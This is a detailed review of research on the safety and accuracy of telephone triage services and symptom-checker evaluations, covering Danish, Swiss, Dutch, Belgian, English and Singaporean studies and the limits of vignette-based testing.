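Denmark has run two models of telephone triage side by side since 2014, which allows an unusually good comparison. In the Central Denmark Region, GPs answer the out-of-hours line without decision software. In the Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, the 1813 helpline employs registered nurses, who must use decision software, and doctors from various specialties, for whom it is optional. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) randomly sampled 1,294 recorded calls from the two services. Students beeped out anything that would identify the service or the call handler's profession. Then 24 doctors who worked on these lines scored the calls, one doctor per call, on a seven-point scale from severe under-triage to severe over-triage.

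The researchers called an error "clinically relevant" if the doctor rated it moderate or severe. A mild error meant the call could have been rated somewhat more or less urgent.

| | GPs (423 calls) | Nurses with software (430) | Other doctors (441) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, clinically relevant | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Under-triage, mild errors included | 17.8% | 10.3% | 17.8% |
| Over-triage, clinically relevant | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
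| Over-triage, mild errors included | 11% | 23% | 20% |
| Average length of call | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 1 s |

Including mild errors more than doubles every rate. The nurses' under-triage rate, for example, can be correctly reported as 4% without them or 10% with them.

The nurses made about half as many relevant under-triage errors as the GPs (3.7% of calls against 7.3%) and about twice as many over-triage errors. Their combined error rates were similar, at 12.8% for nurses and 11.6% for GPs, so the two groups seem to differ more in their cut-off for urgency than in skill. The other doctors under-triaged nearly as often as the GPs and over-triaged almost twice as often, so they were probably worse at telling urgent callers from the rest. The numbers are small, with 16 under-triaged calls for the nurses and 31 for the GPs, and the true ratio of the nurses' under-triage rate to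 the GPs' could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.93.

Doctors on the panel tended to score calls more favourably when someone from their own service had answered. Nurses could not benefit from this because none sat on the panel, and they did slightly better once the researchers corrected for it. *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage* (Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023), by much of the same team, examined high-risk calls and also found less under-triage and more over-triage by nurses than by GPs.

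A harder problem is that a panel hears only what the person answering got the caller to say. The doctors rated 28% of the nurses' calls and 36% of the GPs' calls as poor at covering the essential questions. They could tell when a question was missing, but not how the caller would have answered it. The researchers also excluded calls with language difficulties and calls from someone who was not with the patient. These calls are hard to triage, so excluding them probably lowers the error rates.

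### One children's line, judged twice

The Swiss Kids Line gives parents telephone advice on behalf of several children's hospitals. *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage* (Schmitz-Grosz, Sommer-Meyer and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,061 calls over six weeks in spring 2023 and judged some of them by two standards.

Triage staff at the six hospitals assessed 556 children who came to the emergency department after a call, and judged whether each child needed to be there and how soon. They concluded that the telephone line had under-triaged 8.1% of the children and over-triaged 13.7%. A panel of telephone specialists then listened to recordings of the 121 calls that hospital staff considered wrongly triaged, and judged that 75 had been triaged correctly. This reduced the under-triage rate to 3.8% and the over-triage rate to 4.5%.

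The second pair of figures is better known because the researchers lead their discussion with it, but the procedure was almost bound to produce a lower number. The panel never listened to the 435 calls that hospital staff had accepted, so it could not find any errors in them. Some panel members worked for Medgate, the company that runs the line. The researchers acknowledge this and say that people with comparable experience are hard to find in Switzerland.

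The gap also has a legitimate explanation. Hospital staff could see the child, and they usually made their assessment about an hour and a half after the call, when the child's condition could have changed. A parent would mostly care about the hospital's rate, while someone training nurses needs the panel's rate, because the panel judged the nurse only on what she could hear.

Neither rate applies to all calls to the line, because nearly 88% of the 556 children had already been rated "urgent" by telephone. Nurses told more than half of all callers that telephone care was enough, but those families made up under 10% of the judged cases. The data also leave out any child whose parent was wrongly reassured by a nurse and then went to a family doctor or another hospital. None of the under-triaged children in the data needed admission.

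The Swiss nurses, unlike the Danish ones, were the less cautious group. By the hospital's standard, the line's paediatric nurses under-triaged 12.4% of cases and over-triaged 8.3%, while its doctors without paediatric training under-triaged 3.4% and over-triaged 18.6%. The Swiss nurses had long experience with sick children and the Danish nurses had to follow software, and these differences may matter more than whether the call handler is a nurse or a doctor.

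### Actors with scripted illnesses

When actors make the calls, researchers know the answers even to questions nobody asks, because they wrote them beforehand. The best-known study of this kind is *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008), in which trained lay people telephoned 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres over a year, pretending to be patients or parents. They told each of seven stories three times to every centre, for a total of 357 calls, and none of the centres noticed the pretence.

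One story was about a child with a fever who could safely stay at home, and the handlers got it right every time. The other six formed three pairs, and the stories in each pair differed only in one answer, which the actor gave only if the handler asked.

| Story | Deciding detail, if asked | Correct advice | Handlers who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child vomiting | None | Stay at home | 96% |
| Child vomiting | Hit his head that afternoon | Be seen that evening | 2% |
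| Adult with a nosebleed | None | Stay at home | 96% |
| Adult with a nosebleed | New bruises in the past few hours | Be seen that evening | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | None | Stay at home | 94% |
| Adult with a fever | Took malaria tablets irregularly | Be seen that evening | 22% |

Overall, Derkx and colleagues scored 58% of the calls as correct, 41% as under-triage and 1% as over-triage. The 58% overstates how well the handlers judged urgency, because four of the seven stories called for staying at home, and giving that advice to every caller would have scored 57%. The high marks in the table mostly come from handlers giving the same advice on stories where it happened to be right.

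The transcripts show why. On average, the handlers asked 21% of the questions that a panel of GPs had agreed each story required. In the 153 calls where the patient needed to be seen, the handler offered an appointment 17 times, and the researchers could find no clinical reason for seven of those offers. Doctors did not always correct these errors. GPs rang back six of the feverish callers who had mentioned their malaria tablets, and told four of them to look after themselves at home.

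Still, the 41% figure doesn't show how often ordinary callers get too little care, because Derkx and colleagues designed the stories so that a handler who skipped a question would fail. Some of the GPs who checked the scripts also thought the combination of nosebleed and bruises was quite uncommon. No story needed immediate care, so the study provides no evidence about how handlers triage heart attacks.

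*Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers, Smits and colleagues, 2011) reviewed research up to March 2010. On average, telephone triage was safe for 97% of all real callers, 89% of real callers with urgent problems, and 46% of high-risk cases played by actors. "Safe" means the advice was not less urgent than the case required, so over-triage counts as safe, as it did in the test of symptom checker apps that produced a 90.1% score.

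The same service could handle 97% of all calls safely but only 46% of high-risk calls, because high-risk calls are rare. If they make up 5% of calls and the service mishandles 54% of them and no others, 97.3% of its calls are safe.

That arithmetic can't explain the gap between 89% and 46%, since both concern urgent patients. Huibers and colleagues suggest that the study method accounts for much of it. An actor's script fixes the right answer before the call, so any departure from it counts as an error. Experts reviewing a real call often accept several decisions as reasonable, and a problem that sounded urgent often looks less so afterwards. The services also differed. Six of the ten actor studies tested telephone advice from emergency departments and urgent care centres, some of it in the late 1980s. Safety in individual studies ranged from 9% to 100%, so the average deserves little weight.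 Nguyen and colleagues repeat the 46% as the figure for "high-risk groups" without mentioning that the patients were actors.

Nurses can also score almost perfectly on calls made by actors. SALOMON is a French-language protocol that nurses in the Belgian province of Liège used for night-time calls between 2011 and 2019. It has about 50 flowcharts, each for a common complaint, and four levels: an ambulance, a trip to the emergency department, a home visit by the GP on duty, and a later appointment with the patient's own doctor. Brasseur, Servotte and colleagues tested ten nurses on 130 simulated calls just after their training and again three to six months later (*Triage for out-of-hours primary care calls*, 2019). Sensitivity and specificity were both 97% the first time and 99% the second.

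The set-up differed from the Dutch one in almost every important respect. The nurses had volunteered and knew that this was a test. Experts had written the scenarios to cover the full range of the protocol's flowcharts, so every case matched a chart. The median call took 41 seconds in the first round and 33 in the second, which leaves little time for callers who ramble or forget to mention something. The nurses may also have recognised the cases the second time. The study shows that trained nurses can apply this protocol correctly when the caller's story is clear, but it doesn't show how often real callers give a clear story.

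In *Patients' self-triage for unscheduled urgent care*, other Belgian researchers tested an online self-triage platform on simulated cases and estimated a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 69%. By these estimates, the platform was as good as the nurses at catching emergencies but raised far more false alarms. The researchers warn that settings and methods differ between such studies.

### What happened at the hospital afterwards

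Studies based on hospital records can be much larger, because nobody has to listen to calls. The largest one here is of England's NHS 111 line, which takes more than 50,000 calls a day. A call handler without clinical training first asks the NHS Pathways questions. About 24% of callers then go straight to emergency care, 8% go to a GP practice, dentist or pharmacy, and 15% get self-care advice. Roughly half are passed to a local urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, calls them back and triages them again using different software.

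*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) linked 98,946 calls that had been through both stages in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020 to hospital records for the next 24 hours. The table uses the same cut-off, care within two hours, for both stages. Its sensitivities and specificities are calculated from the counts in the paper.

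| | First assessment (call handler) | Second assessment (clinician) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls rated as needing care within 2 hours | 70,428 (71%) | 19,984 (20%) |
| Of these, callers who went to an emergency department | 14,616 (21%) | 9,188 (46%) |
| Sensitivity for going to an emergency department | 78% | 49% |
| Specificity for going to an emergency department | 30% | 87% |
| Sensitivity for hospital admission | 82% | 45% |
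| Specificity for hospital admission | 30% | 82% |

With a looser cut-off of six hours, sensitivity for hospital admission rises to 94% at the handlers' first assessment and 82% at the clinicians' second. At either cut-off, the handlers caught more of the people who were admitted, but they also flagged most of those who were not. At the two-hour cut-off, the clinicians' reassessment removed about 45,000 urgent ratings from people who did not go to an emergency department and about 5,400 from people who did, a ratio of about eight to one.

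Three things make these figures hard to read as accuracy.

- A caller who rightly saw a doctor at an urgent care clinic within two hours, and went home with antibiotics, counts as a false alarm. That depresses specificity at both stages.
- Some people went to the emergency department because the clinician had told them to. Their visit then makes the clinician's rating look correct. The handler's rating gets less help of this kind, because the clinician's advice came last. Hospital admission is a fairer test, since a hospital doctor decides it.
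- The sample covers only calls that handlers passed on, and leaves out everyone whom they sent straight to hospital or told to stay at home. Sexton and colleagues cite an analysis of calls from 2013 to 2017 by Lewis and colleagues, in which 11% of the people advised to look after themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Hospital staff rated 88% of those as urgent.

Sexton and colleagues also looked for possible under-triage, meaning callers whom the clinicians had rated as able to wait more than six hours but who were admitted to hospital within a day. This happened in 1.5% of all calls, and essentially the same callers made up 18.6% of the 7,931 who were admitted. Of these possibly under-triaged callers, 63% went home within a day, and a few had come in for planned treatment. Some of the calls were made during the Covid-19 pandemic, when public messages urged people to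 avoid burdening the health service.

Alexandra Hospital in Singapore set up a helpline in 2020, at first for patients recently discharged from its wards. Non-medical care managers screened the calls, then nurses and doctors took over. In *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore*, Wang, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied 2,879 medical calls up to the end of 2024. They reported 39.6% over-triage and 4.9% under-triage, though these rates depend on the choice of denominator.

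The 39.6% is a share of all 397 callers whom the helpline advised to go to an emergency department. Of these, 157 went but were not admitted, 148 were admitted, and 92 do not appear in the records. Those 92 may have stayed at home or gone to a hospital outside the group. Leaving them out raises over-triage to 51% of the callers known to have followed the advice.

Of the 2,232 callers whom the helpline did not send to hospital, 110 (4.9%) went to an emergency department within three days and were admitted. The 110 are a more worrying share of the people whom hospitals admitted. The helpline had directed another 148 callers to the emergency department who were then admitted, so it had not directed 43% of the 258 people admitted this way to the emergency department. Counting the 94 callers for whom the helpline arranged direct admission to hospital or to a hospital-at-home service as correctly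 directed lowers the share to 31%.

Not all of those 110 were mistakes. The callers were 70 years old on average and many had just left hospital, so some would have been back within three days whatever advice they received. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the admission was related to the call. None of the callers needed intensive or high-dependency care within those three days, which is reassuring, but there were too few calls to rule out rare disasters.

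SALOMON's results with real patients need a different kind of correction. Brasseur, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and validity of an original nurse telephone triage tool*, report a sensitivity of 76.6% and a specificity of 98.3% over 10,207 night-time calls. Compared with the 97–99% sensitivity in the simulated calls, that looks like a serious drop, with another fifth of emergencies missed.

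Most of the drop comes from the way the researchers assembled their table. The nurses referred 3,570 callers to emergency care, but the researchers had hospital data for only the 778 who went to the two university hospitals. They compared these with all 6,637 callers whom the nurses had referred to a GP. The table therefore includes the missed emergencies (about 200) from all the GP referrals, but the correctly spotted ones from only a fifth of the emergency referrals. If the referrals to other hospitals were as accurate as the ones the researchers could check, the nurses spotted about 3,050 emergencies, which raises sensitivity to about 94% and lowers specificity to about 93%. These are rough estimates. The other hospitals received proportionally more children, whom the nurses over-triaged more often, so the true specificity is probably a little lower.

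The criteria for a justified referral were also generous. A referral counted as necessary if the patient had three diagnostic tests, one treatment such as stitches or a drip, or a hospital stay, and many people who arrive at an emergency department in the small hours will have three tests. A miss counted only if the GP who saw the patient then sent them to hospital. Even allowing for this, SALOMON did reasonably well in daily use, and a GP's visit the same night gave most callers another chance to be sent to hospital.

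### Why emergencies get past the person on the phone

The lowest under-triage rate in this literature, 0.04%, comes from a study whose main purpose was to find out why calls go wrong. In *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017) searched the records of Copenhagen's 1813 helpline for calls in which the helpline offered no visit or appointment, the caller rang the emergency number within two hours, and an ambulance took the patient to a hospital that admitted them. They found 327 such calls and divided that number by the 937,056 calls the helpline received in 2014. The definition misses anyone who went to hospital by car, waited three hours, or died at home, and the researchers say it may be too strict to estimate the true rate.

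The study's most useful part is its analysis of 31 recordings concerning 19 patients. The clearest pattern was that patients did not describe their illness the way a textbook does. An elderly woman, whose breathing was audibly laboured, rang with severe abdominal pain that she compared to her past kidney stones. The person answering suspected a stomach infection and suggested two paracetamol and rest. She later rang for an ambulance, and this time the call handler treated it as chest pain. Two of the 19 patients had rung about abdominal pain, but the hospital was later concerned about their hearts, and the records list a missed heart attack for one of them.

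Gamst-Jensen and colleagues call this a fixation error. Once the person answering has settled on a harmless explanation, the rest of the call tends to fit it. Callers often contribute to the error. One man with severe abdominal pain, who turned out to have a gallstone, suggested that he might be constipated or had eaten too much. Other callers were not with the patient, could not describe the problem clearly, or had been drinking. Sometimes the person answering was at fault, as when one told a caller in advance that she would not believe a second call reporting a higher temperature.

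These misses occurred even though 21 of the 31 calls were of acceptable quality on a standard scale for communication in triage calls. Abdominal pain also accounted for 45% of the calls that nurses under-triaged in Liège. In the English data, it was the most common complaint among under-triaged callers, but it was also the most common among all people who went to hospital, and the odds of under-triage were no higher than for most other symptoms.

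The second cause is poor questioning, and the best evidence for it comes from the Dutch calls made by actors. Only about half of the questions the handlers asked were on the GPs' list. For a nosebleed, they often asked about allergies or high blood pressure, which might explain why a nose bleeds but do little to show how urgent it is. They tended not to ask about bruises or how much blood the patient had lost. Poor questioning may also explain why, in the English study, calls of under five minutes had 1.66 times the odds of possible under-triage, judged by later admission, compared with calls of ten to fifteen minutes. Sexton and colleagues suspect that clinicians on the short calls had left some of the software's prompts unanswered.

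Some departures from a protocol help, as when Dutch nurses raised their software's urgency code on chest pain calls. But skipping the questions leaves the protocol without the information it needs. The Danish results are consistent with this, since the nurses who had to follow the software were better than GPs at bringing out the problem and asking the essential questions. Graversen and colleagues can't tell whether the software, the nurses' training or the way the service was organised made the difference.

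The third cause is that the nurse or call handler cannot see the patient. The effect is difficult to measure, but there is some weak evidence from the Swiss line. Hospital staff agreed with the telephone advice in 78% of cases overall but in only nine of 16 skin cases, the lowest share for any complaint. They judged that the line had under-triaged four of the 16, and the panel that listened to the recordings also counted four. With so few cases the difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if parents find rashes hard to describe.

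Some misses are bad luck, because the patient gets worse after the call. Safety-net advice is meant for these cases, but telephone services give it inconsistently. The Dutch handlers covered 40% of the points the GPs wanted callers to hear about self-care and when to ring back. In the Danish calls where such advice was relevant, the panel rated it as poor in 34% of the nurses' calls and 41% of the GPs'.

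### Nurses compared with call handlers who are not clinicians

Health services that are short of nurses want to know whether trained lay people can do this work. The English data give the most direct comparison because a handler and a clinician assessed the same callers, and people on both sides of the question can find evidence in them.

The case for clinicians is that they over-triage less than call handlers. Emergency department visits followed 46% of clinicians' urgent ratings, against 21% of handlers'. The same team had earlier found that clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of the calls that reached them. Sexton and colleagues conclude that the handlers' assessment cannot be recommended as a standalone service, because it would overwhelm clinics, ambulances and emergency departments.

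The handlers did better than the clinicians with the sickest callers. Hospital staff classed 3,003 people in the sample as needing very urgent care or immediate resuscitation when they arrived. The handlers had rated 53% of them as needing care within an hour, and the clinicians only 23%. The clinicians had decided that 493 (16%) could wait longer than six hours, a mistake the handlers made with 159 (5%).

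Much of the handlers' sensitivity comes from the cautious rules of NHS Pathways, which they have to follow, so it doesn't show that lay people are better at recognising emergencies. Handlers also know that a clinician will ring the patient back, so being cautious has few drawbacks for them. Their ratings were still sometimes too low, and clinicians raised the urgency of about 12% of calls. The two groups also used different software, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the software.

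Belgium has tried telephone triage by operators without clinician support. *How accurate is telephone triage in out-of-hours care?* (Morreel, Colliers and colleagues, 2022) tested a new guideline on patients who had walked into emergency departments and GP centres, and compared the operators' advice with the judgement of doctors on the spot. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the operators were right for 71% of the patients, under-triaged 12% and over-triaged 17%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 69% correct and 19% under-triage that Nguyen and colleagues quote for nurses in a Dutch study, because the nurses were talking to actors, while the operators were assessing people who had already decided that they needed a doctor.

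Lay operators may have particular trouble with callers who don't fit a category. *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium* (Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a trial run of the country's new number, operators filed 30% of calls under a protocol called "unclear problem", although the problem was really unclear in only 11.9%. After the wording of that protocol was revised, lay operators filed 6.5% of calls under it in 2018 (756 of 11,622).

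Differences between individual clinicians may matter more than any of this. The 253 clinicians in the English study used the same software, and the three services employed a similar mix of staff. Yet after adjusting for the callers' age, symptoms and time of call, clinicians near the top of the range had about 16 times the odds of under-triaging someone whom a hospital then admitted, compared with clinicians near the bottom. If clinicians near the bottom misjudged 5 in every 100 such callers, those near the top would misjudge about 46. Part of that range may reflect differences in how readily local hospitals admit people. The odds of under-triage were also more than five times as high at one of the three services as at another, and 1.7 times as high between midnight and six in the morning as in the afternoon.

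## What can tests with written patient cases show, and what can they not?

Audits of symptom checkers nearly always use vignettes, and the same checker can score very differently from one audit to the next. Researchers still use vignettes because they allow things that studies of real patients don't.

A researcher can give the same written case to twenty apps, a panel of doctors and a hundred laypeople, then retest each app with it after the next update. Nobody is harmed if the advice is wrong. The researcher can also include as many rare emergencies as the study needs. Germany's 116117 service, which handles out-of-hours medical problems, rated about 7% of its contacts in one recent year as emergencies, so a study of real contacts would have to follow about 1,400 to find 100 emergencies.

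In the conference talk *Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen*, Kopka (2026) ordered the ways of testing from most controlled to most realistic: vignettes by experts, vignettes from the patient's point of view, studies in which people use the tool, entry of past patients' cases, and use in a working service. Vignettes can show whether a tool gives the right advice for a given description of a patient. They do not show whether a real user would produce that description or follow the advice.

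### Textbook cases and real complaints

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support*, point out that clinicians who write textbook cases, like those in the 2015 audit, mostly know the diagnosis already, and perhaps the laboratory results. These cases rarely include the vague complaints that lead people to use an app. Some describe problems that hardly anybody would look up, such as recurring mouth ulcers, which people recognise after the first time.

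Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models*, gave 45 descriptions written by real people to 12 symptom checkers, about 200 American laypeople and five chatbots, and compared the results with those for the 2015 vignettes. In all three groups, performance differed between the two sets, with odds ratios from 1.27 to 3.41, and the ranking of the best checkers and chatbots changed. The change in ranking matters more than the size of the gap, because vignettes are supposed to be good for comparing tools.

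Realism is only one possible cause of the difference. The two sets also contain different shares of emergencies. The checkers' results on the old vignettes dated from 2020, more than three years before the new test, and the laypeople for the two sets came from different websites. Only the chatbots were tested on both sets at the same time with the same prompt, and that prompt told them to choose one of three levels, an instruction patients don't give.

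### The mix of cases

The mix of urgency levels in a test affects overall accuracy as well as the ratio of over-triage to under-triage. El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (*What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*, 2022) tested the Healthily app on 139 vignettes from the Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for British GPs. Healthily paid for the study but had no role in its design or analysis. By the study's final answer key, the app was right for 31% of self-care cases, 63% of primary care cases and 76% of urgent cases (those needing an emergency department or an ambulance).

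The app's overall accuracy was 62% with the study's mix of cases. With the same accuracy at each level of care, it would score 56% on an equal split of cases and 48% among users of whom half needed only self-care, 40% needed primary care and 10% needed urgent care. Accuracy for each level is therefore more useful to publish than a single overall figure.

### Who types the case in

A symptom checker asks questions that a vignette often doesn't answer. The person entering the case has to guess, and people guess differently.

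El-Osta's team had six people enter all 139 vignettes, which made 834 runs. Two were laypeople and four were research assistants, and none had a medical background. They had instructions to assume that every patient was a non-smoker, not pregnant, not obese, and free of diabetes and other serious conditions unless the case said otherwise. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

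κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two people got the same advice in 60% of cases and chance alone would produce 30%, kappa would be 0.43. For the app's triage advice, kappa was 0.48 across all six people. It was 0.73 for primary care cases and lowest, at 0.29, for urgent cases, where a wrong triage level could do the most damage. One passage in the paper describes these figures as agreement with the College's answers rather than among the six people, so the exact values need some caution.

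In *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, Meczner (2024) tried to reduce the variation with stricter instructions. The study came from Healthily itself and used 114 of the same vignettes. In the first phase, three testers entered the cases however they liked. In the second, they used a main complaint that doctors had set for each case in plain English. In the third, they also had to say no to every symptom the vignette didn't mention, unless it was a synonym or broader category of one it did. For a painful knee, for example, testers could say yes to "pain in leg" but not to "pain on walking".

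| Instructions to the three testers | Kappa for triage | All three got the same advice | Two of three did | All three differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free interpretation | 0.51 | 48 of 114 (42%) | 56 (49%) | 10 (9%) |
| Main complaint fixed | 0.66 | 68 (60%) | 37 (32%) | 9 (8%) |
| Main complaint and answers fixed | 0.71 | 73 (64%) | 39 (34%) | 2 (2%) |

Even with the strictest instructions, there was disagreement in 36% of cases. The study used nine outcome categories, so some of those disagreements were small, such as seeing a doctor within 12 hours versus within 48. Each phase also used a newer version of the app, which may account for some of the improvement.

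When the first group repeated the exercise about six months later, each tester got the same triage advice as before in only 50% to 60% of cases. Testers also differed from one another, starting with the first thing they typed. In the free phase, all three testers chose the same medical concept as the main complaint in 21 of 114 cases, and used the same words in four.

Strict instructions for testers make a test more repeatable but can make it less like real use. If the vignette of a man with chest tightness doesn't mention sweating, a tester following the strict rule tells the app that he isn't sweating, though a real patient might say yes. Kopka and Feufel recommend choosing "not sure" instead, which reflects the missing information more accurately, although an app may treat "not sure" and "no" alike.

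Meczner also proposes measuring two abilities separately. One is whether the app interprets the complaint correctly. In a small trial with 51 complaints and three apps, comprehension scores ranged from 53% to 68%. The other is whether the app reaches the right answer when the input matches the vignette exactly. Counting only such entries raised Healthily's diagnostic accuracy from 51% to 56%. A single accuracy figure mixes both abilities with the tester's reading skills.

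### Doctors disagree on the correct level

The answer key also depends on who writes it. El-Osta's team gave the 139 vignettes, without the College's answers, to three GPs who had no connection with the app's developer.

| Level | College's answers | GP 1 | GP 2 | GP 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 22 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Primary care | 85 | 72 | 86 | 41 |
| Urgent care | 32 | 45 | 38 | 83 |
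| Unknown | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The third GP sent more than twice as many patients to urgent care as the second. If an app sent 60 of the 139 there, it would have over-triaged at least 22 by the second GP's judgment and under-triaged at least 23 by the third's. Both GPs were told to base the urgency on the most serious diagnosis they thought possible, so they presumably differed in how unlikely a diagnosis could be and still count as possible.

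The College had based its answers on the most likely diagnosis. For the final key, El-Osta's team combined the two sets of diagnoses and took the urgency from the most serious one. If the list were indigestion, an inflamed rib joint and a heart attack, from most to least likely, the College's method would give the level for indigestion, and the final key would give urgent care. The final key's rule is defensible for an app, but it builds caution into the definition of "correct", so some advice that would count as over-triage under the College's key is correct under the final one.

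The app's score rose from 43.3% to 61.9% when the answer key changed, and the paper presents this as evidence of how much the key matters. The key's effect is probably smaller than that. The table lists 127 of 556 runs as having no triage advice under the first key but only 14 under the final key, although changing the key can't change whether the app gave advice. Without those runs, the score rises from 56% to 63%, a seven-point difference that is still as large as many of the differences between competing apps.

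The same paper's figure of 28.6% for unsafe advice is not valid because it adds 4.3% of the primary care cases to 24.3% of the urgent cases, which are shares of two different groups. The app's advice was not urgent enough in 48 of the 556 runs (8.6%). The 24.3% for urgent cases is the relevant figure for judging safety.

Kopka mentioned in the talk that one way to handle disagreement over the correct triage level is to fix one correct answer, list other plausible ones, and report accuracy against both. This seems sensible. Schmieding and colleagues also accept that several levels may be reasonable when a patient first describes a new complaint, before any tests.

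### Cases that don't separate good tools from bad

Exam boards have long used statistics to find bad questions, and the same methods work on written patient cases. Item difficulty is the share of checkers that get a case right, so a high value means an easy case. The item-total correlation measures how strongly success on one case is related to the score on the others, across all the checkers tested. A negative value means that weaker checkers tend to do better on the case than stronger ones, which makes the ranking less reliable. Test developers usually want a correlation above 0.2.

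Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, had already found that the older vignette sets did poorly on these measures. Four of the 45 cases in the 2015 data were solved by every checker or by none, as were three of the 48 in the Australian data. Many other cases had correlations near zero or negative.

Skipped cases also make checkers' scores hard to compare, because the cases each checker processes can differ in difficulty. Only two of the 15 checkers in 2015 gave advice on all 45 cases. On average, 69% of checkers solved the cases that Symptomate processed, while 46% solved those that HealthyChildren processed, so Symptomate's cases were easier. Adjusting for difficulty with the capability comparison score changed the rank of most checkers in both data sets.

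To repair a set, Kopka and Feufel first drop every case that nobody solves and every case with a negative correlation. Then they keep the cases with the highest correlations within each type of symptom, so that the mix of symptoms stays the same. This reduced the 45 real descriptions to 27. Symptom checkers' overall accuracy on the 27 correlated almost perfectly with their accuracy on all 45 (r = 0.995). This is limited evidence for the method, because the 27 cases are part of the 45 and the researchers used the same data to choose the cases and to check the choice.

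The method is weak on emergencies. The full set contained two, and the version for symptom checkers kept one, so a checker scores either 0% or 100% on emergencies. The correlation can also be misleading, depending on how researchers calculate it. An app that sends everyone to hospital gets every emergency right but scores badly overall, so if the sample includes several such apps, good emergency cases can correlate negatively with total accuracy. The 2024 procedure avoids this by comparing each case only with others of the same urgency. The later SCARF framework describes the same step as predicting overall performance, and anyone who follows that wording literally could delete emergency cases, which matter most.

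The method did not work for the five chatbots tested, all from 2023. Every one failed the same nine cases, and their answers varied so little that most correlations could not be calculated.

### Published cases

Developers could have tuned their checkers on the 2015 vignettes, and more cases have become public since. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* (2024) published all 400 of its cases online. For *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (2025), a GP chose 51 vignettes, 90% of them from earlier published evaluations.

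None of these studies measured how much earlier exposure to the cases improves an app's results. This exposure can occur without cheating, since developers looking for material to test a new version will find the same public sets. Chatbots may be exposed to the cases unintentionally, because models learn from text on the web. A fair test would need cases that stay unpublished at least until the results are in.

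### Cases from people deciding whether to seek care

Three groups have tried to find better cases. Kopka, Napierala and their colleagues call their method RepVig, short for representative vignettes, and the 45 real descriptions are the first set produced with it. The idea comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who argued that researchers should sample the situations they want to draw conclusions about instead of constructing them.

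The team collected posts from two weeks of June 2023 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer medical questions. They drew posts at random from a pool of 8,794 and assigned each one to a quota or rejected it. The quotas were based on the symptoms people had entered into a real symptom checker, with five cases of muscle or bone pain, for example, and one each of headache and chest pain. The researchers corrected typing errors and added metric units but otherwise left the patients' words unchanged. Two doctors then set the urgency levels.

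These cases are better evidence about ordinary use than the textbook ones, but the team rejected posts longer than 1,000 characters and posts with too little detail, such as a single sentence about a sore foot. Many real users type only a sentence like that. Nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts, so the doctors' answers rest on the text alone. The set has two emergencies in 45 cases, which is close to a realistic mix but far too few to measure missed emergencies reliably.

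### Cases from a national triage service

In *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) started from about 3.2 million assessments that Germany's 116117 service and its joint desks with emergency departments recorded between November 2023 and October 2024. They randomly sampled 50,000 and used software to group those with similar questions and answers. They kept the groups with at least 30 assessments and added 16 smaller groups made up entirely of emergencies. This gave 514 groups covering 96.8% of the sample.

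An algorithm then produced one typical case for each group. For 126 groups it used a real assessment, and for the other 388 it composed one from answers common in the group. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, turned the answers into readable vignettes. When the researchers checked 50 vignettes, they found one invented statement and four distorted ones among 761 question-and-answer pairs.

The main advance is that each vignette has a weight, the number of assessments in its group. If a tool under-triages a vignette with a weight of 200, the error represents 0.4% of the sample, or roughly 12,700 contacts a year. Testers can therefore include many emergencies (49 of the 514 vignettes) and still estimate how often a tool would fail in the real population.

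The weights are only approximately right. The service rated 14.0% of the sampled contacts as not needing care within 24 hours, but only 7.7% of the weighted vignettes are in that category. An estimate of over-triage from these cases would probably be too low, because the least urgent callers make up about half their real share. Women are also over-represented, at 71% of the vignettes against 57% of the contacts.

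Condensing a hundred callers into one typical caller leaves out unusual cases. The details given by the woman in Copenhagen who compared her pain to past kidney stones would probably be lost in a group with ordinary abdominal complaints. An early review by medical experts also found contradictions within some vignettes, such as timelines that didn't fit together. Five medical experts are due to revise the cases and set the correct urgency levels, but for now the ratings come from the service's own software. The team has not yet tested other tools on the set. It plans to publish the finished cases, so developers will be able to see them, as they can with all the others.

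### Cases that had already gone wrong

Reports of past mistakes are a third source of cases. Platform24 tested its own checker in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, using reports made to the Swedish national inspectorate from 2010 to 2021. Seven doctors who had not helped develop the checker each entered every case.

The checker's accuracy score of 91% counted only advice at the correct level on a five-level scale. Its safety score of 94% also counted any advice that was too urgent.

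The answer key came from the Swedish national triage guidelines, which the checker's own rules are also based on. Three clinicians who co-wrote the study applied those guidelines to each case. The scores therefore mostly show how closely the software follows the guidelines when a doctor enters the symptoms. They are much weaker evidence that following the guidelines would have caught the illness.

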